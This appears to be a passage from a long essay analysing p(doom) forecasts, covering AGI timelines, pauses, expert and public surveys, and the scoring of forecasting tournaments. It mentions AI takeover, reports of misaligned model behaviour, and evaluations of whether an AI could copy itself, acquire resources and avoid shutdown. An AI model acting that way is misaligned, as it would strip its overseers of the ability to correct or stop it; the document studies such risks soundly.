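| MacAskill's result | 4.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |

(Taylor's inputs for 2045 actually multiply to about 16%, which doesn't change the order.)

They treat a future in which nothing on the list goes wrong as close to the best possible, so each result is a p(flourishing) by a very demanding standard, assuming AI does not take over. Both think 2035 is the best of the three dates. In 2027, AI might improve so fast that a small group could use it to seize power. Taylor puts the risk of such a coup at 22% if the United States gains a decisive lead in 2027, but only 7% if it does so in 2045. But by 2045 she gives China a 50% chance of gaining that lead, up from 10% in 2027, and she thinks there is about an even chance that a Chinese lead would put a handful of people in control.

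The effect of AGI's arrival date on overall p(flourishing) also depends on the risk of AI takeover. Suppose that risk is 30% if AGI arrives in 2027, 20% in 2035 and 15% in 2045. These figures are invented, but they follow Forethought's view that the risk falls with later arrival. Multiplying Taylor's results by the chance of avoiding takeover gives a p(flourishing) of about 15%, 22% and 12%. Comparing p(doom) alone would clearly favor 2045 over 2035, but flourishing would also be less likely, and the chance of an outcome between takeover and flourishing would rise from 58% to 73%.

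Taylor and MacAskill put little trust in their numbers. They had expected longer timelines to lead to better futures, and they write that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on a different day, could easily have made 2027 look best. Much of the result depends on guesses about which country will lead and how its leaders will behave. Taylor's and MacAskill's results also differ from each other by a factor of three to five, far more than either's results vary between dates. For p(flourishing), a reader would learn more by asking what standard someone uses than when they expect AGI.

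### Arrival dates and forecast windows

A short forecast window can make someone who expects AGI to arrive late look much less worried than they are. In *Justin Helps (@Primer on YouTube) is Worried about AI Takeover*, Justin Helps, who runs the YouTube science channel Primer, told Shapira that his p(doom) is 70% by 2100 but only about 5% by 2040. He called these "somewhat loose numbers".

Shapira separates the question of whether AI can kill everyone from the question of whether it will if it can. Helps put the second at about 95%. His other answers then imply roughly a 5% chance that AI will be capable of it by 2040 and a 74% chance by 2100:

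0.05 × 0.95 ≈ 5%

0.74 × 0.95 ≈ 70%

Nearly all of the difference between 5% and 70% therefore comes from when he expects dangerous AI to arrive. If he thought it had an even chance of arriving by 2040, his estimate for that year would rise from 5% to about 48%. His estimate for 2100 could not exceed 95%.

Helps thinks that AI will probably cause a catastrophe within the lifetime of children born today. But a list of only near-term estimates would make Helps look less worried than Hubinger, who gives a probability of more than 10% for a window that ends about four years earlier.

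Lifland's figures also show that a change in timelines can have a large effect on a ten-year p(doom) but a small one on a p(doom) with no deadline. If catastrophe follows soon after AGI, his 2022 answer implies a risk of about 5% by 2030. With the illustrative timelines, the risk by 2030 is 30%, but the total for all time rises only from about 50% to 56%.

A catastrophe could come years after AGI arrives. In an Astral Codex Ten post listing his opinions, Alexander defines AGI as AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He expects a gap between that arrival and the point of no return, after which people could no longer stop AI. He gives the gap a 25% chance of lasting less than 3 years, 50% less than 10 and 75% less than 50.

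If the length of the gap doesn't depend on the arrival date, those figures imply roughly a one-in-five chance of passing the point of no return by 2036. Alexander's p(doom) of 20%, twice Hubinger's estimate, has no deadline. Limited to the next decade, it would be at most about 4%, less than half of Hubinger's.

### Alexander's estimate with a pause

Alexander's timelines assume that there is no international pause in AI research. But he also gives a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree to a well-designed pause before the point of no return. He wonders whether he should therefore lower his p(doom) from 20% to 12%, since

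0.6 × 20% = 12%

This calculation assumes that a pause removes all the risk, and that worlds with a pause would otherwise have been as dangerous as worlds without one. Alexander rejects both assumptions.

He thinks a pause is more likely in worlds that are already safer. If AGI takes longer to arrive, or a frightening accident warns people in time, governments have a better chance of agreeing on a pause and researchers have a better chance of solving alignment. Suppose half of all possible worlds are fairly safe, with a 5% risk, and half are dangerous, with a 35% risk. The average is 20%. If a pause happens in 60% of the safe worlds and 20% of the dangerous ones, its overall probability is 40%. Even a pause that removed all the risk would then lower the total only to

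0.5 × 0.4 × 5% + 0.5 × 0.8 × 35% = 15%

Alexander also argues that a pause mostly postpones the danger, and that "p(doom) calculations don't give points for delay". He thinks a good pause could last 20 to 50 years, but somebody might still build a dangerous AI afterwards. If a pause only halved the risk in the worlds where it happened, the total risk in this example would be 17.5%.

That is close to his actual view. He thinks his real estimate is a few points above 20% without a pause and a few points below it once he allows for the chance of one. He rounds both to 20% because readers object to figures like 18%. If he means 22% without a pause and 18% overall, the risk with a pause must be about 12%, because 0.6 × 22% + 0.4 × 12% = 18%.

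His view that a pause helps alignment only "a little" is harder to reconcile with another of his estimates. He thinks p(doom) would be 20 points lower if an excellent alignment team had plenty of computing power and years to work than if a mediocre team had to rush. A pause of several decades would provide the years, though not necessarily the team or the computing power. If time accounts for even half of those 20 points, a pause should help more than "a little".

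Pauses may also be more likely in dangerous worlds, if governments agree to one only after a frightening accident. Alexander thinks there is a 50% chance of such a warning shot before the point of no return. He expects it to help by frightening people into acting. But someone who saw the accident mainly as evidence that alignment was failing could reasonably raise their p(doom) after hearing that a pause had begun.

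His point about delay holds only for a p(doom) without a deadline. Hubinger's estimate covers only ten years, so a 20-year pause that began tomorrow and held would remove nearly all of the risk it includes, even if AI killed everyone in 2050.

### How timelines have moved

Timelines have become much shorter since Lifland posted his question. In September 2022, *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* reported that Metaculus gave AGI an even chance of arriving by 2041, and that Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, had just moved her median for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040. By the time Shapira interviewed Helps, the Metaculus estimate was 2032. *Broad Timelines* reports that the site's average forecast of the time left until AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5 within five years. According to the same post, many people known for long timelines now expect human-level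 AI in 10 or 20 years.

Some of the people who expected AGI soonest now expect it later. Alexander, who worked on the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (April 2025), writes that the group's timelines are now longer than those in the scenario. Within the group, he agrees more with Lifland's later dates than with Kokotajlo's earlier ones. He says he has not changed his own mind since *AI 2027*, because he said at the time that there was only about a 20% chance of events moving that fast.

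Few people have published both their timelines and their p(doom) more than once for the same event and period, so it is hard to tell whether they have changed one to match the other. Alexander has kept both his timelines and his p(doom) of 20% roughly the same. Bengio had brought his timelines forward by decades when he gave his own 20%, but he hadn't published an earlier p(doom) to compare it with. Hinton gave over 50% in 2024 and 10% in 2026, a period when AGI was coming to seem closer, but the two figures can't be compared directly because the later one covered only extinction within a decade.

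If estimates like Lifland's are right, even a dramatic change in timelines should raise a p(doom) with no deadline by only about six points. That would be hard to notice in the answers of someone like Christiano, which vary by much more from day to day.

AI progress that shortens people's timelines can also change how dangerous they think AGI will be. Alexander finds today's language models "surprisingly friendly", and Helps says that talking to Claude, which seems nice, has lowered his p(doom) a little, though he admits the niceness could be a mask. But Robins became more worried after reports of misaligned behaviour in such models. Lifland's 60% risk estimate for AGI arriving between 2025 and 2030 predates ChatGPT, so anyone who updates the arrival dates in his table should reconsider that estimate too.

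## What surveys of experts show

People who publish their estimates, as Lifland, Alexander and Hubinger did, may not be typical of their field. Surveys also reach researchers who would not publish an estimate themselves.

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, runs the largest series of expert surveys. Since 2016 it has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and in leading journals, with 352, 738, 2,778 and 1,580 respondents, according to *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) explains that readers can compare the years because most of the questions stayed the same. The table compares the last two rounds with other recent surveys.

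| Who answered | Date | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (2,778 in the whole survey; 15% response rate) | October 2023 | probability that "future AI advances" cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" | median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Other respondents in the same survey | October 2023 | the same, "within the next 100 years" | median 5%, mean 14.4% |
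| AI researchers (1,580 in the whole survey; 10% response rate) | December 2024 | same as the first row | median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| 111 AI experts (10% response rate) | published 2025 | whether "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated" | 43% agree |
| 59 leaders in AI safety and existential risk | February 2026 | probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" | median 25%, mean 34% |
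| Audience at a public event at Harvard | published March 2026 | adapted from the first row | median between 40% and 60%, mean 50.5% |
| Over 2,000 adults in each of six countries | September 2026 | how great the risk is that AI destroys humanity | 55% to 65% say at least "moderate" |
| 103 AI researchers | October 2026 | AI's long-term effect on humanity | 48.5% expect a good effect, 9.7% an extremely negative one |

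### Three wordings in 2023

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the results of AI Impacts' 2023 survey, in which each participant received one of three questions about extinction. Nearly half received the general version. Others received a version with a 100-year limit, and their mean answer was 14.4%. The third version covered only extinction or disempowerment resulting from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and the median answer was 10% and the mean 19.4%.

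The median probability for extinction from losing control of AI was twice the median for extinction from AI advances in general. This is inconsistent, because losing control is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be the more likely of the two. Different people answered the two versions, so nobody contradicted themselves. The most likely explanation is that naming a specific cause makes a catastrophe easier to imagine.

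The 100-year limit made much less difference, lowering the mean by less than two points. Perhaps most of those who expect a catastrophe expect it within a century. Respondents may also have paid little attention to the limit, in which case a survey p(doom) is less informative about timing than the question's wording suggests.

### The December 2024 round

AI Impacts carried out its fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. It emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. It received 2,052 replies and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The results came out the month Coxon resigned, but the researchers had answered almost two years earlier.

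The median answer to the general question doubled from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a fairly small share of respondents change their answers. If 48% of respondents say 10% or more and the rest say 5% or less, the median is at most 5%. If 3% of respondents change their answer from 5% to 10%, the median becomes 10%. The doubling is therefore weak evidence that researchers became twice as worried.

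Across all three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. The political commentator Richard Hanania reports consistent figures, with a quarter of the answers at or below 1%, half at or below 10%, and three-quarters at or below 25%.

These quartiles also show how much a minority affects the mean. The lowest quarter of answers can average at most 1%, the next at most 10% and the third at most 25%. For the overall mean to be 18.3%, the highest quarter must average at least

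4 × 18.3% − 1% − 10% − 25% ≈ 37%

A quarter of the respondents therefore account for at least half of the mean. Most respondents gave an answer below the 18% mean, so a newspaper that reports "AI researchers see an 18% chance of doom" overstates the typical answer.

The same researchers disagreed about the best pace for AI development. When AI Impacts asked which global pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster one, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. But 72% wanted more research on AI safety.

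Their timelines also depended heavily on how the question was worded. They gave a 50% chance that by 2042 machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, which AI Impacts calls high-level machine intelligence. In 2016 the date was 2061. But when AI Impacts asked when machines could take over every occupation, the date was 2098. Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Portfolio reports that the researchers behind the survey don't know why the gap is so large. Anyone who combines these timelines with a p(doom) has to choose between two dates 56 years apart.

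### Dividing 100% among five outcomes

AI Impacts also asks respondents to suppose that high-level machine intelligence exists, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity:

- extremely good, such as rapid growth in human flourishing
- on balance good
- more or less neutral
- on balance bad
- extremely bad, such as human extinction

This question gets a p(flourishing) and a p(doom) from the same person under the same condition. The respondent can't leave out the middle outcomes, as Amodei did, or give only a p(doom). *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) reports that the median answers in the 2016 round were 20% for "extremely good", 25% for "good", 10% for "bad" and 5% for "extremely bad".

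The median for each outcome may come from a different researcher, so the five medians together don't necessarily describe a typical researcher's answers. For example, if three people each put 100% on a different outcome, the median for each of the five outcomes is 0%.

In 2023, 68.3% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. About a third of all respondents (48% of 68.3%) therefore held both views. Of those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

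Someone who heard only the p(doom) of a researcher in that optimistic third might mistake that researcher for a pessimist. This supports asking about both outcomes, though it doesn't show that readers would pay attention to both answers.

The "extremely good" category is much easier to reach than MacAskill's standard for flourishing. A researcher who expected a common-sense utopia would surely call it "extremely good", even if MacAskill thought it wasted most of the future's potential. The 20% is also conditional on high-level machine intelligence being developed, so it isn't an overall p(flourishing).

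Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the objection that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. The five-outcome question partly addresses this, since it offers two good outcomes alongside the bad ones. Across that question and the three about extinction, between 38% and 51% of the 2023 respondents gave the worst outcome at least a 10% chance. The wording can explain some of the concern, but respondents were also concerned when the question gave equal space to good outcomes.

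### What safety leaders think

In February 2026, before a summit on AI safety and existential risk, 59 people who lead or influence work in the field estimated the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median estimate was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and all the answers from 5% to 95%. Nine people answered 70% or more.

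These figures are higher than the AI researchers' 10% and 18%, but this question didn't mention AI, so it covered every cause. One respondent said most of their probability came from the later effects of technological advances, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation.

Respondents also understood disempowerment differently. One didn't count a future in which human preferences keep a major influence, even if humans as they exist today are gone. Another put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they said might not be bad. Two people could therefore expect the same future and give very different answers, like Alice and Bob in the discussion of King's post.

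The respondents' median date for an even chance of AGI was 2033. They defined AGI as AI that can fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, including manual ones, and some said their dates would be earlier if the question covered only computer work. People with earlier dates tended to give higher risks, but the correlation was only −0.25, so the dates account for about 6% of the variation in the risk estimates. This is closer to Lifland's view that the arrival date makes little difference than to the steep fall in the Metaculus answers, but a comparison between people can't show how any one person's risk estimate would change if their timeline did.

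Respondents with a high p(doom) didn't always want more money for work on AI takeover. On average, respondents slightly favoured giving fewer resources to preventing takeover by misaligned AI. But 43 of the 59 wanted more effort to stop people from using AI to seize power, and the group also favoured more work on making the future better if humanity survives.

The organisers warned that people who work on existential risk have usually already concluded that it deserves attention. One attendee complained that the summit had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, and guessed that those present represented about 30% of the thinking on AI safety. Other critics said that pause campaigners and academic machine learning researchers were separate groups with their own views. The 25% helps show what this community thinks, but surveying more of its members wouldn't make it a better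 estimate of the risk.

### Who replies

The average can depend heavily on who is surveyed. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the mean among a Harvard audience before the event was 50.5%, about three times the 16.2% that AI researchers gave in 2023. The paper attributes the gap partly to who chose to attend and partly to more than two years of progress in AI. The question was also different. Attendees chose from ranges instead of writing a number, and the organisers had added "unimpeded" in brackets, which may have led some people to leave out the chance that governments step in.

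AI Impacts contacts researchers directly, which is better than polling an audience that came to hear about the risk. But about nine in ten of those it invited in 2024 didn't reply. Suppose worried researchers were more willing to answer, so that 26% of those who replied put the risk at 25% or more but only 13% of the others would have done so. The share among everyone invited would then be

0.1 × 26% + 0.9 × 13% ≈ 14%

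That is about one researcher in seven, so even with a strong bias of this kind, many researchers would still have a high p(doom). The survey could also be biased in the opposite direction. Portfolio reports that it probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, because these companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts draws from.

A larger problem is that AI Impacts asks experts in building AI systems about the future of civilisation. In the discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, one commenter defended the low response rate but pointed out that very few respondents had thought at length about AI's long-term effects.

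### Familiarity with the arguments

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tried to find out why the answers differ. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The 111 who replied rated how well they knew various concepts and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI.

The experts' answers formed two clusters. Those in one saw AI as a tool that humans can control. They tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off if they behave badly, and that people overstate the catastrophic risks. Those in the other expected advanced AI to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and wanted more caution.

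Safety researchers disagreed much more strongly than academics or people in industry with the statement that we can always turn off badly behaved AIs. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), they averaged 1.29, compared with 2.93 for academics and 2.71 for people in industry. However, safety researchers made up only about a tenth of the sample, and most came from a single fellowship in Cambridge.

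The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with the ideas that worry safety researchers. One of these is instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems with different final goals will pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. (Field's summary gives the share who had heard of it as just 21%, which is inconsistent with the 37% who knew at least a little about it.) A third knew at most the name of the alignment problem.

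Field concludes that people who want to communicate about AI safety should start by explaining its concepts. That would help if unfamiliarity with the concepts causes the lack of concern, but people may instead be unfamiliar with them because they find the danger implausible and have little reason to read about it. The most worried respondents were also slightly less familiar with practical machine learning, so critics could cite a lack of knowledge against either group.

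Of those surveyed, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least 20% agreed with both statements. These views are compatible, because someone who puts the risk at 3% can think it deserves attention and also think that people who put it at 50% are exaggerating.

### Worries, expectations and probabilities

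Surveys that don't ask for a probability often seem to contradict those that do. In a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk when asked an open question about what worried them most. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that a larger group worried about controlling or aligning future AI, and that most were more concerned with how people use today's systems.

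A researcher can have a p(doom) of 10% and still name disinformation as the main worry, because it is already happening. Similarly, in AI Impacts' 2024 survey, 83% of respondents had substantial or extreme concern about AI making it easier to spread false information over the next 30 years, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. The 3% figure therefore shows that extinction isn't most researchers' main concern, not that they think the risk is small.

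Questions about what experts expect can mislead in a similar way. The publication Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers in early October 2026, and 48.5% expected AI to have a very good or fairly good effect on humanity in the long run. Another 19.4% expected a somewhat negative effect and 9.7% an extremely negative one, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. That 9.7% is a share of people, not an average p(doom). If all 103 researchers had given a 60% chance to a good future and a 40% chance to extinction, they could all have chosen a "good" answer, leaving "extremely negative" at 0%.

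The same researchers were less optimistic about AI that can improve itself. Of them, 30.4% found it very plausible that such a system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 33.3% found it somewhat plausible. Nearly 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. Sandle (2026) reported in November, in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping that development. If that was the Cybernews survey, more than a tenth must have wanted to stop it altogether.

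Experts who give percentages may mean something far milder than human extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 kinds of risk over three rounds, in which they read one another's reasoning and revised their answers. They judged 18 of the risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. But "catastrophe" meant over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. A single hurricane can cost more than $100 billion, so these estimates can't be compared with Hubinger's 10% chance that everyone dies.

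### What the public says

The polling firm Public First surveyed over 2,000 adults in each of six Western countries for Politico on 13–15 September 2026, a few days after Coxon's resignation became news. In each country, between 55% and 65% of respondents saw at least a "moderate" risk that AI will destroy humanity. On average, 12% said it almost certainly would.

"Moderate" is as vague as Sherman Kent's "serious possibility", but asking the public for numbers may not help much. In the survey that titotal cites, the median answer was 600,000 times lower when the question gave examples of rare events and asked for odds in a "1 in X" format. Most people probably have no settled probability of extinction for a poll to measure.

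Polls are more useful for finding out what the public wants, since people can have a preference without having a p(doom). Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* reports that 45% to 51% of respondents, depending on the country, preferred to pause further AI development to reduce the risks, while 30% to 40% wanted to continue for its benefits.

In a 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, 56% of AI experts and 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. The experts' optimism fits with the five-outcome answers, in which most respondents thought a good future more likely than a bad one but didn't rule out a terrible one.

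### Which experts to trust

Hanania asks what a non-expert should do with estimates that range from almost nothing to 100%. He writes that people can usually trust experts when they agree, but that this field "can't agree on anything".

One option is to trust the people who have studied the danger most closely, which would favour the safety leaders' 25%. But people who already believe AI is dangerous are more likely to choose to study the danger. Similarly, theologians know the arguments for God better than physicists do, and more of them believe in God, but few atheists would change their minds for that reason. A second option is to trust AI researchers in general. Self-selection affects them less, but many of them have barely considered the question. A third option is to trust people who have made accurate forecasts on other subjects. Their estimates in the 2022 tournament were far lower.

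An outsider who can't choose between the experts could give every AI researcher's estimate equal weight, which produces the mean, about 18%. This counts the highest estimates because even a small chance that the most worried researchers are right adds to the risk. But at least half of the 18% comes from the most worried quarter. An outsider who thinks this group has noticed something the others missed should choose a higher figure, or a much lower one if they think its members have talked each other into worrying.

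Examining the disagreements behind the estimates may be more productive than comparing the estimates. Field's respondents split over whether people could always turn off an AI that behaved badly. An outsider can read the arguments about that, and look at how current systems behave when someone tries to shut them down, without first deciding whose p(doom) to believe.

About half of the AI researchers who answered in 2024 put the risk of extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more, and three-quarters put it at 25% or less. These results contradict the popular claims that AI researchers dismiss the risk or that they expect such an outcome.

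A reader who commented on Hanania's article argued that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction justify very similar policies, because both are far too high. This argument is convincing for measures with small downsides, but less so for the halt in the earlier example, which was worthwhile only if the risk was above 2%. At 17%, that halt prevents more than eight times as much expected harm as it causes, but the quarter of researchers who put the risk at or below 1% should reject it.

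Another commenter warned against using low estimates as an argument against regulation, because the people who gave them may expect governments to regulate. Suppose a researcher puts the risk at 40% without strict rules and 5% with them, and thinks there is a 90% chance that governments will adopt them. Her answer to a survey would be

0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 5% = 8.5%

If a minister took that answer as reassurance and dropped the rules, her estimate would rise to 40%. AI Impacts' general question doesn't specify what governments will do, so some of the low answers in its surveys may come from people who expect governments to act.

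## Whether such forecasts can be tested

One way to choose between experts is to wait and see whose forecasts come true, but this requires forecasts with a definite event and a deadline. Many p(doom) figures have neither. Amodei gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", without a date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) restated this as a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades. If a disaster in 2050 killed a third of humanity, Amodei's forecast would presumably have come true, but the institute's version would not.

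### Why nobody can score an extinction forecast

Tetlock, who studied superforecasters, found that many pundits were too vague for anyone to hold them to account. He proposed tying each forecast to something measurable, setting a deadline and waiting. Harford remarks that waiting is "not wholly satisfactory" when the forecast is that all humans will die.

If a forecast of human extinction comes true, nobody is left to record it. People can therefore score such forecasts only if extinction hasn't happened, and the lowest forecast will then always score best. Someone who gave extinction a 0% chance would get a perfect score, even if the real risk had been 30%.

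The Brier score, in which lower is better, also barely separates low forecasts from one another.

| Forecast of extinction | Score if people survive | Score if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 0.998 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.980 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.810 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If people survive, the Brier scores of the forecasters who gave 0.1% and 1% will differ by 0.000099, although one thought the danger ten times greater. On an ordinary question, raising the forecast for an event that happens from 60% to 61% improves the score by about 0.008, which is 80 times as much. The two forecasters' scores would differ substantially only if people went extinct, and then nobody would be left to record them.

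Survival provides a little evidence about who was right. Someone who gives extinction a 10% chance within a decade, as Hubinger roughly does, gives survival 90%, while someone who says 1% gives survival 99%. If everyone is alive in 2036, the result favours the lower forecast by 99 to 90, or 1.1 to 1. A reader who had trusted both forecasts equally should then put 52% on the lower one and 48% on the higher. Only very high estimates over short periods are easy to test this way. If the higher forecast had been 90%, survival would favour the 1% forecast by almost 10 to 1.

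A good record on other questions is weaker evidence than it seems, because a forecaster whose 20% and 70% forecasts come true at those rates has not shown that she can tell a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk.

Researchers can also score forecasters immediately by rewarding them for predicting what other skilled forecasters will answer. This method, called reciprocal scoring, gives people a reason to think hard about a question that nobody will ever settle. But it measures agreement, so if the whole group makes the same mistake, the forecasters who match that mistake most closely get the best scores.

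### The 2022 tournament

The most ambitious attempt to get reliable estimates was the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Over four months, 169 people forecast risks from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, among other things. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 80 were superforecasters and 89 were experts. The Irish Times reports 89 superforecasters, so one of the two may have swapped the numbers.

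Participants went through four stages of discussion. The institute rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes the plan as using teams and cash prizes to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill at prediction, and letting the two groups converge on good answers.

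The AI experts and superforecasters didn't converge after months of debate. The experts' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was still 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. The superforecasters' median for an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity was 2.1%. Someone who held both of the superforecasters' medians would expect slightly fewer than one in five such catastrophes to end in extinction.

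Because the tournament produced no agreed estimate, later articles could choose between two figures. IDM reported the tournament's estimate of the risk of extinction from AI as near 3%, without mentioning that this was the AI experts' figure. The Irish Times attributed the superforecasters' figure of 0.38% to superforecasters "and other experts".

One participant wrote in a comment on Astral Codex Ten that the tournament and its website weren't designed for examining particular disagreements in depth. The participant thought this mostly didn't matter where people differed in degree, but was a serious problem for AI, where they disagreed about fundamentals. The participant also said that most of those worried about AI had only a surface-level understanding of machine learning and hadn't engaged with substantial criticism of their views. Another critic had made a similar complaint from the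 opposite side.

The prizes may not have helped much either. A cash prize can reward someone for changing their mind about a question that closes in 2024, because the organisers will know the answer, but it can't do so for a question about 2100.

### Looking for questions that would change people's minds

The institute followed the tournament with a longer exercise on AI, for 11 sceptics and 11 people who were worried. The median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20% in the worried group, all of them experts, and 0.12% among the sceptics, most of them superforecasters. The institute had chosen both groups for their views, so the 0.12% doesn't represent superforecasters in general. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten said they knew at least ten superforecasters who were very concerned about AI.

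Participants worked together to find questions that would be settled by 2030 and would most change their estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Participants' answers implied that settling this question would narrow the 20-point gap by only about one point. Neither group moved far towards the other during the exercise.

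To see what a better question would look like, suppose a worried researcher puts p(doom) at 20% and a sceptic puts it at 1%.

| | Researcher | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the answer is yes | 60% | 5% |
| p(doom) after a yes | 30% | 10.5% |
| p(doom) after a no | 5% | 0.5% |

Each person's two possible estimates, weighted by how likely that person thinks each answer is, must average out to the current estimate. For the researcher,

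0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 5% = 20%

A yes would leave the gap at about 19 points, but a no would shrink it to 4.5. The question is useful because the two people expect different answers. If they both gave yes the same probability, the answer might still happen to narrow the gap, but on average the gap would stay at about 19 points, provided the researcher remained the more worried of the two.

People who disagree about 2100 may expect much the same from the next few years, which would explain why good questions were hard to find. The groups also disagreed much less about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low wellbeing within the next thousand years. One of the sceptics, also commenting on Astral Codex Ten, stressed that the group broadly considered even a risk of 0.1% to 1% "frighteningly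 high" and thought the risk rose substantially over longer periods. Much of the groups' disagreement was therefore about timing, which also explains the difference between Justin Helps's 5% by 2040 and his 70% by 2100.

The institute has also looked for such questions more systematically. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and worked with them to write 75 questions. A conditional tree is a branching diagram of possible events, in which the answer to each question changes the probability of what follows. Someone who fills one in before the events happen can't easily claim afterwards to have expected them. A p(doom) of 20% becomes partly testable if the forecaster also commits to lowering it to 13% should a certain event not happen by 2028.

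### How the nearer forecasts turned out

When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Some covered AI, and both groups had badly underestimated its progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
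| Score on MMLU, a test of exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology. This made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology, where both groups expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts.

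Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Both groups did much better than educated members of the public, but as individuals they failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The formulas did well partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. A formula that assumes no change would also get a perfect score on every extinction question for as long as no extinction occurred.

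The institute had hoped that accuracy on early questions would show whose long-term forecasts to believe. But the most accurate participants weren't noticeably more or less worried about long-term risk than the rest. The correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. So the superforecasters' record in this tournament doesn't support choosing their 0.38% over other estimates. This fits the view in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that skill at ordinary forecasts doesn't justify relying on an extinction estimate. However, only some of the 38 questions were about AI, so a score that also covers topics such as hydrogen prices could hide a link between worry about AI and accuracy on AI questions.

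More forecasts can be checked in 2030, including a tournament forecast on whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* argues that leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. Its example from 2026 is a forecast from that summer that gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematical questions with million-dollar prizes, before the end of the year.

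The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public new questions in regular waves. In a wave that closed on 10 June 2026, the median expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, and a 50% chance by 2030. Two days later, according to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models.

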